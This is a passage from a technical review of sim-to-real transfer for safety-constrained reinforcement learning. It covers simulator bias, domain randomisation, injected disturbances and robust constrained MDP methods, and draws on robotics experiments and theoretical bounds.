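In the example, both actions have the same simulator error. Usually a simulator is more wrong about some policies than others, and this biases the choice between them. Suppose 100 policies all have a real cost of 12 and the budget is 10. The simulator estimates each cost with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Any one policy has about a 2 per cent chance of appearing to be within budget, but there is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 will. If the engineers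 then choose a policy that appears safe, they will choose one whose cost the simulator underestimates.

Muratore and colleagues describe a simulation optimisation bias for reward that arises in the same way. Drawing more simulators reduces that bias, but not an error that every simulator shares, such as the missing tyre forces.

Reinforcement learning searches more thoroughly than choosing among 100 fixed policies, because each update moves the policy towards whatever scores better in simulation. For the race car, that means taking corners faster, since the simulated car never skids. This moves the policy towards the states where the simulators are most wrong. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) also warns that racing policies may exploit simulated dynamics that are more stable than those of any physical car.

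*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) gives a five-state example of such exploitation. In simulation, the shortest route to the goal passes through a state where the real robot gets stuck. The best policy for the simulator takes that route and so never reaches the goal in reality, whereas a policy trained on the real system reaches it by another route.

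They observed similar behaviour on a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand. Policies trained on human demonstrations succeeded in 37.8 per cent of real trials on average across eight tasks. After further training in simulation, with no restriction on how far they could move from the demonstrations, the policies succeeded in 61.8 per cent of simulated runs but only 17.8 per cent of real trials, less than half their original real-world success rate.

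In one task, the hand had to push a small ball into a goal. The policy learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball, which worked in 91 per cent of simulated runs but only 20 per cent of real trials. In another, the robot had to screw in a light bulb, and it twisted so hard that it pulled the fixture's stand off the table. Yu and colleagues had randomised the size, mass and friction of objects in their simulators and added external forces, but this evidently did not remove the shortcuts.

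Shortcuts did not cause all of the gap, because in two of the tasks these policies also failed every simulated run. Each task also had only 8 to 24 trials, and the training had no safety limit. A limit on contact force might have prevented the blow to the table, if the simulator calculated the force correctly. But another result supports the explanation that the search exploited simulator errors. When Yu and colleagues kept the policy at or close to actions that the demonstration-trained policy could already produce, training in simulation raised the real-world success rate to 89.9 per cent.

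Underestimated costs leave a safety limit open to the same kind of exploitation. In all six of their simulated tasks, As and colleagues found that ordinary domain randomisation underestimated the cost on the test system by more than did their method, which discourages actions with uncertain outcomes. This fits the bound, although averaging costs over settings could also explain part of it.

### Randomising forces, delays and actions

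Engineers can also respond to structural mismatch by randomising more than physical parameters. They can push the simulated robot at random, delay its commands or add noise to its actions. These disturbances don't have to reproduce the missing physics exactly, because a policy that copes with many kinds of disturbance may also cope with effects that nobody modelled.

Broad randomisation may still help when the simulator's structure is wrong. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) credits "wrong" but varied simulators with dramatic progress in transferring policies to real robots. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* favours measuring the parameters engineers can identify, but describes structural mismatch as the case where breadth should help most.

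How much randomisation helps depends on the kind of mismatch. If the simulator includes a delay, varying its length covers real delays within the chosen range. Random pushes can represent gusts and bumps, and a push that stays constant throughout a run can represent a steady imbalance. Action noise can represent a motor that carries out commands imprecisely.

A skid is harder to cover because it depends on what the car is doing. The car slides outwards in every fast corner and hardly at all in slow ones. Independent pushes with an average of zero mostly cancel out. After 100 steps, their combined effect is typically about 10 times that of a single push, compared with 100 times if they all go in the same direction. Action noise could imitate a wide turn by weakening the steering, but noise that is independent of the car's state is very unlikely to do this in every fast corner. Adversarial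 noise could be chosen to do so, within whatever size limit the engineers set.

Cha and colleagues tested this distinction on their walking robot. They first showed that changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding a torque at the joints. The simulator's equations fix the form of that torque, so varying the parameters can cover the real robot only if the torque that represents the gap between simulation and reality has the same form. The simplified motor models in many simulators cannot produce some kinds of friction, or the uneven pull of a motor as it turns.

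The researchers compared ordinary parameter randomisation with two alternatives. One applied random forces to the joints and varied motor strength. The other used a small neural network, with new random weights in every run, to turn the robot's state into extra torques, so the disturbance depended on what the robot was doing. All three methods included random delays. The researchers then added springs to the simulated robot's joints, a feature none of the training simulators had, and commanded it to walk at 0.8 metres per second. The average speeds, in metres per second, were as follows:

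| Training method | Normal joints | Joint friction and damping at their largest training values | Springs added to the joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised parameters | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Random forces | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| State-dependent torques | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Random forces helped with normal joints but barely helped with the springs. State-dependent torques helped much more with the springs, though the robot still walked at less than half the commanded speed. On the real robot, all three methods performed similarly on the laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat, every policy trained with randomised parameters fell, while some trained with random forces and all trained with state-dependent torques completed the walk.

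In another simulated test, random forces worked less well than randomised parameters. Cha and colleagues widened the randomised ranges by 10 per cent beyond their training limits and varied ground friction more. Policies trained with random forces succeeded in 77.9 per cent of runs, compared with 89.5 per cent for randomised parameters and 98.4 per cent for state-dependent torques. These experiments are good evidence that richer disturbances make a robot more robust, but they measured walking and did not test whether a policy stayed within a cost budget.

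Even rich disturbances have limits that someone must choose. Cha and colleagues capped the extra joint torque at 50 newton-metres and assumed that the simulator was nearly right when the robot was at rest and touching nothing. They hypothesised that random networks cover more of the possible gaps, and they needed tests outside the training simulator to support this. *Tackling Sim-to-Real Mismatch Through Sampling-Based Disturbance Observers* (2026) argues that sim-to-real adaptation methods in general remain tied to the variations represented during training or adaptation. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) cautions that the real system may lie outside the randomised ranges.

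Simulation alone cannot supply that guarantee. If the policy stays within budget in a thousand new simulators with every disturbance the engineers can think of, that shows it copes with more draws from the same family, but not that the real machine belongs to that family. In the two-action example, the simulators would produce the same data whether the real chance of state 1 after a₁ was 0.6, which is safe, or 0.7, which is not, so no analysis of those data can tell the two cases apart. The engineers need real measurements, or some independent reason to believe that the gap is below a certain size.

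Even if the disturbances cover the real system, a limit on average cost can let easy cases offset hard ones. Cha and colleagues left half of their simulated robots undisturbed because the robot needed undisturbed practice to learn a proper gait. If engineers added a cost limit to such a set-up, the undisturbed half would lower the average cost, even if the real robot behaved like the disturbed half.

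## What experiments and theory say for and against wide randomisation

The most direct test of whether a wider range ensures that a safety limit is met is the simulated throttle experiment by As and colleagues. They tried four ranges: 0.4–0.6 (the default), 0.3–0.7, 0.2–0.8 and 0.1–0.9. The test car, which had tyre physics that the training cars lacked, exceeded its budget with every range.

The pessimistic training method that As and colleagues propose kept the cost within the limit on the same test car, using only the default range of 0.4–0.6, so the failures cannot be due to an unachievable limit.

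Even so, the experiment covers one task and one parameter. All four ranges are centred on 0.5, so each widening added as many weak motors as strong ones. A range extended only upwards might have done better. The problem is also easier than the one tested here if an engineer's simulator has the right tyre physics and only the motor's strength is unknown.

The experiment also doesn't identify the cause of the failure. Averaging over easy and hard motors could have caused it, and so could the lack of tyre forces in the training cars. If the training cars had tyre forces too, any remaining overrun would point to the averaging. Testing on a car that follows the bicycle model but has a throttle of 0.8 would show how much widening the range helps when only a parameter is wrong.

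As and colleagues concede that for some problems "simply enlarging Ξ could generally improve safety", but they argue that pessimism is necessary when safety must be ensured. The throttle experiment alone cannot establish that pessimism is necessary. Their two-action example supports this better, because no choice of training distribution in it leads to the safe action. There is also evidence that enlarging Ξ can improve safety, mostly from experiments in which the randomised parameters were the ones that changed at test.

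### Choosing the parameters

In 2023, Queeney and Benosman compared several training methods on five simulated tasks. In one, a cart had to swing up a pole. In the other four, a two-legged or four-legged robot had to walk or run. Every run lasted 1,000 steps, and a policy was allowed up to 100 steps in which the cart's position, a joint's speed or a joint's angle was outside its safe range.

They trained each method five times per task, then tested the policies on machines with a different pole length, torso length or torso density. The table shows reward and cost relative to ordinary safe training, which used a single simulator.

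| Training method | Tests within the limit | Relative reward | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation over the parameter that changed at test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation over a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Random changes to each simulated step, averaged | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| The same changes, with extra weight on bad outcomes | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
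| An adversary that sometimes takes over the controls | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Randomising the right parameter cut failures from 49 to 24 per cent of tests and gave the highest reward. Ordinary safe training in effect uses a range of zero width, so this is good evidence that some width can improve safety. The training range covered only the middle half of the test values. If those values were evenly spaced, at least a third of the passed tests were on machines outside the training range.

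Randomising a different parameter on each machine achieved almost nothing, although the ranges were proportionally wider. For the cart, the successful version varied the pole's length by 12.5 per cent either way, while the unsuccessful one varied the pole's mass by 50 per cent. For the two-legged robot, the successful version varied torso length by 33 per cent, while the unsuccessful one varied ground friction by 43 per cent. Percentages of different quantities are not strictly comparable, since halving a pole's mass may change its motion less than shortening it by an eighth. This is a reason to judge a range by its effect on the machine's motion rather than by its percentage width.

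The random changes to each step are the strongest evidence for general variety. For this method, Queeney and Benosman ran only one simulator. They stretched or shrank the change in every component of the state at each recorded step by up to 20 per cent, then averaged the predicted costs. This did nearly as well as randomising the right parameter, without requiring a guess about which parameter would differ at test.

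They also varied the size of these changes, from 10 to 40 per cent either way, on the two running tasks. Larger changes kept the robots within the limit more reliably but lowered the reward. Widening the range therefore improved safety here, but the training also gave extra weight to bad outcomes, so the comparison doesn't show whether widening would have helped as much with a plain average.

The failures that As and colleagues report on their other five simulated tasks are also consistent with parameters missing from the randomisation. In one task, a small robot had to reach a target without touching vases or entering hazard zones. Training varied the strength of its forward motor by up to 0.2 either way, a range that contained the whole test range and was four times as wide. But training held the robot's mass and joint damping fixed, and both changed at test. Ordinary domain randomisation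 broke the limit in this task, as it did in all the others.

Later experiments on task success likewise found large differences between parameters:

- *Digging.* In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), a simulated excavator succeeded less than 70 per cent of the time when training left out variation in the soil or in the obstacles. Leaving out variation in the camera reduced success only to about 80 per cent.
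- *Handling objects.* *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) varied five features of the simulated scene. Camera position and table height improved success on a real robot more than background, lighting or clutter did, and varying all five worked best.
- *Riding a bicycle.* For *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), the researchers varied fewer parameters than an earlier project but over wider intervals. They found no clear benefit from randomising the strength of the motors' response.

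These results support randomising more of the relevant parameters, since adding one usually helped. They provide much less evidence about widening the range of a parameter that training already varies.

Simulation can also be a poor guide to which parameters matter. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) tested a drifting car in 100 simulated trials per policy, with tyre properties and disturbances varied more broadly than usual. The fully randomised policy succeeded in 75 per cent of trials and a policy trained without random disturbances in 80 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. On the real car, only the fully randomised policy worked. An engineer who relied on the simulated trials could have removed the random disturbances from training as useless.

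The choice of variation matters in software too. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that call software tools, using noisy text, decoy tools, misleading tool names and descriptions, and runtime errors such as time-outs. It measured how often a model made the correct call, which reflects accuracy, not harm.

Training a small model on unrelated variation (noisy text and decoys) raised its accuracy on misleading descriptions from 18.8 to 23.0 per cent. Accuracy rose to 30.3 per cent when a training set of the same size included misleading descriptions.

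In another comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained the model on everything except runtime errors. This still removed about 27 per cent of the accuracy loss that runtime errors caused, because the model retried more often instead of giving up. It gave up in about 240 cases, down from 380, but made about 462 wrong calls, up from 428. Both outcomes count as failures on the benchmark. A limit on harmful actions might count only the wrong calls, in which case the training could have made the result worse.

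### Training beyond the expected range

*AffordSim* (2026) includes a cleaner test of width, in which a real robot arm had to put a banana on a plate. The banana's position varied within a 10 cm window in the real trials, while the simulated training used windows of different sizes. The table combines the results for four policies, each with 10 trials per window, and omits a fifth that never succeeded.

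| Training window | Training demonstrations | Real successes out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | 300 | 2 |
| 10 cm | 300 | 7 |
| 15 cm | 675 | 10 |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 12 |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 11 |

A window twice as wide as needed gave the best result, which supports the common advice to leave a margin. Widening it further to 30 cm brought no gain. Similarly, the walking robot of Cha and colleagues had smaller speed errors with intermediate ranges than with narrow or wide ones.

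The evidence for the margin is weak, however, because the difference between 12 and 7 successes out of 40 could easily be due to chance. The researchers also added demonstrations as the window grew, to keep the number per unit of area constant, so the policies with wider windows learned from more data. The trials measured only success and did not test whether the policies were safe.

A margin helps most where a policy would otherwise have to act just outside the conditions it was trained on. If the real motor might be slightly stronger than measured, training up to a somewhat higher strength lets the policy practise with such a motor. This argument applies equally to safety and success, but only if training penalises failures at the edge of the range, which a safety limit averaged over the whole range may not do.

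### How memory lets one policy fit many systems

The strongest theoretical case for randomisation comes from *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, which analyses how much reward a policy loses by training on many systems instead of the real one. Suppose there are M simulators, all equally likely in training, and one is identical to the real system, but the policy is not told which one. The policy runs for H steps, and its loss is the reward that the best policy for the real system would earn minus the reward it earns.

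The theory also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest average reward among all policies that can use their full history. It also assumes that in every simulator, suitable actions can take the system from any state to any other within D steps on average, so the system can recover from any mistake.

Memory matters because it lets the policy work out which system it is in. When the simulators are clearly different, a simple strategy is available:

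1. Go to states where the simulators predict different outcomes, and act there.
2. Rule out the simulators whose predictions fit the observations badly.
3. Follow the best policy for the simulator that remains.

Suppose this strategy loses at most C in every simulator. Domain randomisation may produce a quite different policy, but that policy has the highest average reward, so its average loss is also at most C. Its losses in the M simulators therefore add up to at most M × C. None of these losses is negative, because no policy can get more reward in a simulator than the best policy for that simulator, so no single loss can exceed the total. The loss on the real system is therefore at most M × C, which is 60 with 20 simulators and C = 3.

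If every pair of simulators differs by a fixed amount somewhere, identification is quick and the loss grows only with a power of the logarithm of H. Without that condition, the bound is

loss ≤ constant × D × √( M³ H log(MH) ).

Simulators that are hard to tell apart often behave almost alike, so confusing them adds little loss at each step. Ignoring the logarithm, if a run is 100 times as long, the bound on the total loss is 10 times as large, so the bound on the loss per step falls to a tenth. A policy without memory has no such guarantee, and in the worst case it keeps losing a fixed amount per step. For some sets of simulators, no policy can avoid a total loss of order √(DMH).

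This is consistent with experiments. In the puck experiment of Peng and colleagues, giving the policy memory raised its success rate on the real arm. OpenAI's 2018 robot hand also used a policy with memory, trained entirely in simulation with random friction and joint damping. Its 2019 successor solved a Rubik's cube. According to Zhou and colleagues, training for the cube began with a narrower range, which was widened as the policy improved. These successes are the best evidence that one policy can handle a very wide range, though they concern skill at a task rather than safety.

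The theory does not, however, recommend the widest possible range. Real parameters are continuous, so the chance of drawing the exact real system is zero, and M gives way to the chance ν of drawing a simulator close to it. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between nearby simulators, and "close" means within a distance ε, then

loss ≤ C/ν + Lε.

With ν at 10 per cent, the first term is 10C. Doubling the width of three uniformly sampled parameters cuts ν to 1.25 per cent and raises that term to 80C, even if C stays the same. If the range excludes the real system, the bound does not apply. The best range under this theory is therefore just wide enough to include the real system. Since nobody knows exactly where the real system lies, the range needs some extra width in practice.

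*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares domain randomisation with robust control, which prepares for the worst plausible system. It studies linear systems, in which doubling the state and the action doubles their effect on the next state. It concludes that domain randomisation can use data more efficiently than robust control and be easier to compute, provided that engineers choose the sampling distribution carefully. However, the controller only minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort, and has no separate safety budget.

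### Why a bound on lost reward does not bound cost

The step from average loss to real loss depends on losses never being negative. A policy cannot make up for a poor result in one simulator by exceeding the maximum in another. But when costs are measured against a budget, low costs in some simulators can offset an overrun in another.

The argument would carry over if training minimised the average cost instead of keeping it below a budget. The excess over the lowest achievable cost is never negative, so the same reasoning would limit that excess to M × C. But a race car trained only to minimise collisions would stay still. Constrained training is meant to let the policy incur cost up to the budget to earn more reward, and the theory does not constrain which simulators that cost falls on.

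Another gap is the assumption that one simulator matches the real system. In the throttle experiment, a policy with memory could compare the test car with every throttle from 0.1 to 0.9 and either rule them all out or settle on the closest match. In both cases, it would not learn how to recover from a skid.

### The first seconds of contact

Even if the real system's parameters are within the training range and the policy has memory, the policy cannot yet identify the system it controls at the start of each run. A few seconds of poor control hardly affect the average reward over a long run, but harm may occur during them.

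Suppose the race car is on a floor with either good or poor grip. In a gentle turn, the car's heading changes by 1.2 degrees per step with good grip and 1.0 degree with poor grip. Random variation in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The policy needs about 136 steps to tell the two floors apart with a 1 per cent chance of error. At 50 steps per second, that takes 2.7 seconds, and a car moving at 2 metres per second travels more than 5 metres in that time.

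With a discount factor of 0.99, those 136 steps also carry about three quarters of the weight in the expected cost. In the theory of lost reward, the identification period is a small fraction of a long run, but a discounted safety limit gives it the most weight.

The policy could learn faster by cornering hard. If the difference between the floors grew from 0.2 to 1 degree per step, 6 steps would be enough to tell them apart, because the number of steps needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. But cornering hard on a slippery floor is what causes a skid. The strategy behind the theory first seeks out informative states, and the states that are informative about a safety limit may be the dangerous ones.

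A policy with memory can instead start gently and speed up as it gathers evidence about the floor. Constrained training may produce this behaviour, since early crashes count towards the limit. But if the limit applies to the average across floors, the policy may start fast on every floor when few of them are slippery, because the crashes on those few can leave the average within the limit.

Some mistakes are also impossible to recover from, so the assumption that every state remains reachable fails. For example, a delivery robot at the top of a ramp that may be icy can earn 0.5 per step by working where it is, or 1 per step at the bottom. If the ramp is icy, the robot falls on the way down, breaks and earns nothing more. Compared with the best choice, it loses 0.5 per step if it stays when the ramp is dry or goes down when the ramp is icy. Memory doesn't help, because the robot can't detect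 the ice until it falls. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* likewise proves that, without the reachability assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to H.

One response is to let the policy stop when its training no longer gives reliable guidance. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies this for policies that imitate an expert. The method uses recordings of the expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only of the expert's states in the test environment. Many candidate policies may match the training recordings perfectly and still disagree in unfamiliar states. The method runs one candidate, checks each of its actions against a small group of others, called validators, and stops at the first disagreement.

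A small group of validators is enough, by a symmetry argument. If 19 validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same set of candidates, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the policy in control on any recorded run, so the challenger is strictly first at most one time in 20. Goel and colleagues use game theory to derive from this a random way of choosing validators that works about as well against every candidate, including the unknown expert. On about 95 per cent of the recorded test runs, the policy would then stop by the first step at which it departs from the expert.

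For policies without randomness, two quantities provably shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recordings: the chance of a needless stop in the training environment, and the extra penalty, compared with the expert's, that the policy incurs before it stops in the test environment. For a given maximum total penalty per run, the number of recordings needed does not grow with the length of the run. A wider range of simulated physics offers no comparable protection, because it trains the policy on more conditions but gives it no rule for recognising when that training does not apply.

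The guarantee requires someone to have already operated the real system well enough to supply the recordings, so the method does not help with the first run on an untried machine. The guarantee also compares the policy with the expert rather than with a budget, so if the expert exceeds the budget, the policy may also exceed it. Finally, it counts cost only until the policy decides to stop. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, a car moving at 3 metres per second needs about 0.9 metres to brake, so a policy that decides to stop half a metre from an obstacle will still hit it.

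## Requiring the limit to hold in the worst simulated system

When a limit applies to the average cost, safe settings can offset dangerous ones. Engineers can prevent this by applying the limit to every setting separately. Training then solves a robust constrained Markov decision process (robust CMDP):

maximise min J(π, p) subject to max C(π, p) ≤ d

The minimum reward and the maximum cost are both taken over every system p in an uncertainty set U, which contains the possible dynamics under which the policy must stay safe. If the maximum cost is within the budget, every system in U meets the budget. Among the policies that satisfy this constraint, the objective is to find the one whose minimum reward is highest.

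### Why a wider set now adds caution

Suppose the engineers enlarge U to U′. Every system in U is also in U′, so a policy's highest cost over U′ is at least as high as its highest cost over U. Widening the set can therefore rule out policies but never make new ones acceptable.

For the race car with the straight-line cost, 10 + 20(ξ − 0.5), widening the range lowers the real car's cost if the limit must hold in the worst simulated system, but not if it must hold only on average. The largest cost is 12 on the narrow range, 0.4–0.6, and 18 on the wide one, 0.1–0.9. Suppose the budget is 10 and retraining multiplies the cost by the same factor at every throttle. Training must then cut the cost by a sixth on the narrow range and by four ninths on the wide one, so a real car with a throttle of 0.6 has a cost of 10 after narrow training and about 6.7 after wide training. Training on the average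 leaves its cost at 12 in both cases, because the average is already 10 on both ranges.

The worst-case requirement also prevents safer systems from diluting the effect of a dangerous combination of motor, floor and delay, however rarely that combination comes up. But a random batch of simulated cars will often miss it during training, so robust methods usually search for the worst system.

If the real system is in U and the policy's largest cost over U is at most d, then C(π, real) ≤ d. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) states this guarantee for any policy that solves the robust problem, but it holds for any policy that passes the worst-case test, optimal or not. Such a policy is within the limit on the real system from its first run, whatever the training distribution. The guarantee covers only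 expected cost, and it does not apply if the real system is outside U.

### Choosing the set

The simplest set to choose is a parameter box, which contains every simulator whose settings lie within the chosen ranges. For the race car, that means every throttle value from 0.1 to 0.9. All the simulators in the box share the same structure, so a box of bicycle models contains no car that skids. A policy that must be safe with the strongest motor will drive more slowly, which may also prevent skids, but the guarantee does not cover them.

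Alternatively, engineers can start from their best single simulator, the nominal model, and define a ball around it. For each state and action, the ball contains every probability distribution over next states within a distance ρ of the nominal model's. It can therefore include physics that no parameter describes, such as the real system in the two-action example.

The measure of distance matters as well as the radius. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) analyses three common measures. Two of them, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the chi-squared distance, compare the probabilities of each outcome and become infinite if the alternative system can produce an outcome that the nominal model rules out. The bicycle model has no randomness, so it rules out every next state but one. A ball around it by either measure therefore contains only the bicycle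 model itself, however large the radius.

The third measure, total variation, is the share of the probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, regardless of how far it moves, so a slide of 1 centimetre and a slide of 10 metres are equally large errors. Optimal transport also includes the distance moved, as the Wasserstein distance does in the bound on real cost. If the state is only the car's position, a transport ball with a radius of 2 centimetres contains every car that ends each step within 2 centimetres of where the simulator puts it. That includes cars that skid gently, but also cars that drift towards the nearest obstacle on every straight, so the policy must allow for drift that no real car shows.

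### Why the problem is hard to solve

The race car usually earns its lowest reward with a weak motor, because it reaches the goal late, and has its highest cost with a strong one. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues explain how this undermines the primal-dual method (*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, 2024). In a single system, the program can combine reward and cost at every step into one score, r − λc, and train as usual. In the robust problem, the lowest reward comes from one car and the highest cost from another, so no simulated run produces the combined score.

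The weight λ raises a second difficulty. In an ordinary CMDP, under mild conditions, some value of λ gives the weighted problem the same optimal value as the constrained one. This is called strong duality. Its proof uses the fact that any mixture of two achievable patterns of visits to states and actions is also achievable. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) points out that this mixing property can fail when each policy faces its own worst system, and proposes a method without such weights. According to *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026), strong duality generally fails in robust CMDPs, although some researchers have recovered it for restricted classes of policy.

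Even for one fixed policy, computing the worst cost is NP-hard without some assumption about the set of simulated systems, as Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*. This means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The usual assumption is *rectangularity*, which allows the worst dynamics to be chosen separately for each state and action, even if the choices are inconsistent with one another. The program can then work backwards, finding the worst next step from each state and adding up the results.

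The rectangular assumption is convenient, but it can overstate the danger. Suppose the race track has a downhill stretch where only a strong motor causes a crash, and a ramp where only a weak motor lets the car roll back into a barrier. Each accident counts as 10 towards a safety limit of 12. A real car has one motor, so it can have at most one of these accidents. A rectangular adversary can use the strong motor on the hill and the weak one on the ramp, for a total of 20, so the method rejects a policy that stays within the limit on every possible car. This error is on the safe side, but it makes the policy more cautious than the engineers' uncertainty requires.

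Under *s-rectangularity*, a weaker version of the assumption, the adversary chooses the dynamics separately for each state but jointly for all actions in that state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the worst-case return remains computable in this case. If the set of possible dynamics is also convex and compact, a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal, but without convexity the best policy may need to depend on the history as well.

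Ganguly and Ghosh use a small example to show that adding a safety limit can make memory necessary even with a rectangular set. A machine moves with equal probability to state A, which earns a reward of 1, or state B, which earns one safety point. It then reaches a final state, where the policy chooses between a reward of 1 and a safety point. The policy must average at least one safety point in the worst system. With memory, it can choose whichever it has not yet earned, so every run yields a reward of 1 and one safety point.

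If the adversary can shift the probabilities of A and B by 0.1, a policy without memory has to allow for B coming up only 40 per cent of the time, so it must choose the safety point in 60 per cent of runs. Its reward is lowest, at 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, when A comes up only 40 per cent of the time. Ganguly and Ghosh restore the lost 0.2 by giving the policy its remaining budget as an input. For the race car, that would mean adding the cost incurred so far to the policy's inputs.

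### The epigraph method and its withdrawn guarantee

Kitamura and colleagues proposed in 2024 to replace the weighted sum with a search for the highest reward that a safe policy can secure. Their method is named after the epigraph form, a standard way of moving an objective into the constraints. They describe it for an objective to be minimised, and the explanation below adapts it to a reward.

1. Set a reward target y halfway between the lowest and highest values still under consideration.
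2. For the current policy, compute the reward shortfall, y − min J, and the cost overrun, max C − d.
3. Take the larger of the two, find the system that produces it, and change the policy slightly to reduce it in that system.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of updates and keep the policy with the smallest larger gap. If that gap is zero or negative, the target is achievable, so the search continues above y. Otherwise it continues below y.
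5. Return to step 1. Ten rounds narrow the interval by a factor of 1,024.

Each update in the epigraph method follows a single system, so the method does not add a push towards reward in one system to an opposing push towards safety in another. Kitamura and colleagues proved that such pushes can cancel out and leave training stuck at a poor policy, even with only two systems. They tested the epigraph method on small, randomly generated problems with five limits each. It quickly found policies within the limits, while the weighted-sum methods failed to do so in some settings.

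They also claimed to have proved that the method always finds a nearly optimal policy, but have since withdrawn the claim. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) refutes it with a counterexample that has three states, two actions and two possible systems. Always choosing the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, while always choosing the first has a worst-case cost of 0.1. Yet every small move away from always choosing the second action raises the worst-case cost, so small updates never move the policy far from it. This can happen when two systems tie for the worst and any small change that lowers the cost in one raises it in the other.

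A better search method is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. In the same 2026 paper, Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal memoryless policy for a robust CMDP with several limits is NP-hard, even with a rectangular set. Deciding whether any such policy meets all the limits is also NP-hard. With a single cost and a rectangular set, however, small updates can find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, provided that training starts from every state with some probability. Under that policy the race car stands still, and the difficulty returns when the car must also earn reward.

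The withdrawal affects the search for a policy more than the safety of a policy already found. If a reliable calculation puts the worst cost within budget, the policy is safe throughout the set, however it was trained. A search that gets stuck can still miss a better policy or fail to find a safe one that exists.

Ganguly and colleagues drop the repeated halving and minimise one quantity, the larger of the scaled-down objective and the worst overrun. On four small problems, their program ran about two to six times as fast as the epigraph method. In a pole-balancing task with neural networks, it was the only method they tested that met the limit. They also claim that the method reaches a nearly optimal policy in a modest number of updates. That claim predates the hardness result and is hard to reconcile with it, so for now the experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

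### Disturbing the robot's actions

These algorithms mostly suit problems with few states. According to As and colleagues, robust methods are well founded but hard to scale, and usually require engineers to change their training programs substantially. A less demanding approach is to disturb the policy's actions during training, in the hope that a policy that tolerates the disturbances will also tolerate different physics.

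Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a small simulated robot to move around without entering hazards. In one version, the executed action was (1 − α) times the policy's action plus α times random noise. In another, a trained adversary chose the disturbance to raise the safety cost.

The theorem assumes that the training and target systems share actions, that the target's states can be translated into training states without losing information about safety, and that the possible target dynamics differ by a bounded amount. The training budget must also be no larger than the target budget. Under these conditions, there is a distance δ such that any policy that is safe in every system within δ of the training system is also safe in every target system. The proof sets δ to the largest distance from the training system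 to any target system.

The theorem therefore restates the basic guarantee for a ball wide enough to contain the target. Engineers cannot use it to work out how large δ is, or how much noise makes a policy safe throughout the ball. Zubia and colleagues acknowledge that theory links α to δ only in special cases, and they chose α by experiment.

Each policy was tested on 64 combinations of mass and friction, with values from 0.5 to 1.5 times those used in training. The table shows the highest expected cost among the 64 for policies trained with random noise.

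| Noise weight α | One hazard, budget 5 | Five hazards, budget 8 | Eight hazards and eight vases, budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805 | 863 | 537 |
| 0.06 | 843 | 353 | 635 |
| 0.12 | 874 | 843 | 90 |
| 0.17 | 781 | 693 | 725 |
| 0.23 | 2 | 91 | 286 |
| 0.29 | 3 | 96 | 859 |
| 0.35 | 135 | 272 | 834 |

In the easiest task, two of the policies trained with noise stayed within budget on all 64 machines. In the harder tasks, noise sometimes cut the worst cost by more than 80 per cent, but no policy met the budget on every machine. No policy trained against the adversary did so in any task. The results also rise and fall as α increases, so an engineer cannot assume that more noise makes a policy safer. Zubia and colleagues caution that the results come from one batch of policies, so they do not show which noise level is best.

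These policies then guided robots learning a new task on the altered machines. The guide took over from the learner once a cost occurred. On a machine with 1.5 times the mass and half the friction, a learner whose guide had been trained with noise incurred almost no excess cost from the start. Another guide had been safe on all the altered machines in its original task, but it protected the learner very poorly on some of them in the new task.

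### Perturbing the next state

Queeney and colleagues apply the worst case to the results of actions. They record transitions from one ordinary simulator, and a small neural network slightly alters the next state in each to raise the predicted future cost. If the simulated car moved 10 centimetres forwards, the altered record might show 10.2. The cost critic learns from the altered records, so it predicts higher costs wherever a small error would be dangerous. A second network alters the next states to lower the predicted reward.

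They prove that, under technical conditions, finding the worst distribution in a transport ball is equivalent to finding the worst such shift in the next states. This replaces a search over all possible dynamics with a search over small shifts. But the neural networks only approximate the worst shift, and in practice the size limit applies to the average over recorded steps, so the full guarantee does not hold for the trained policy.

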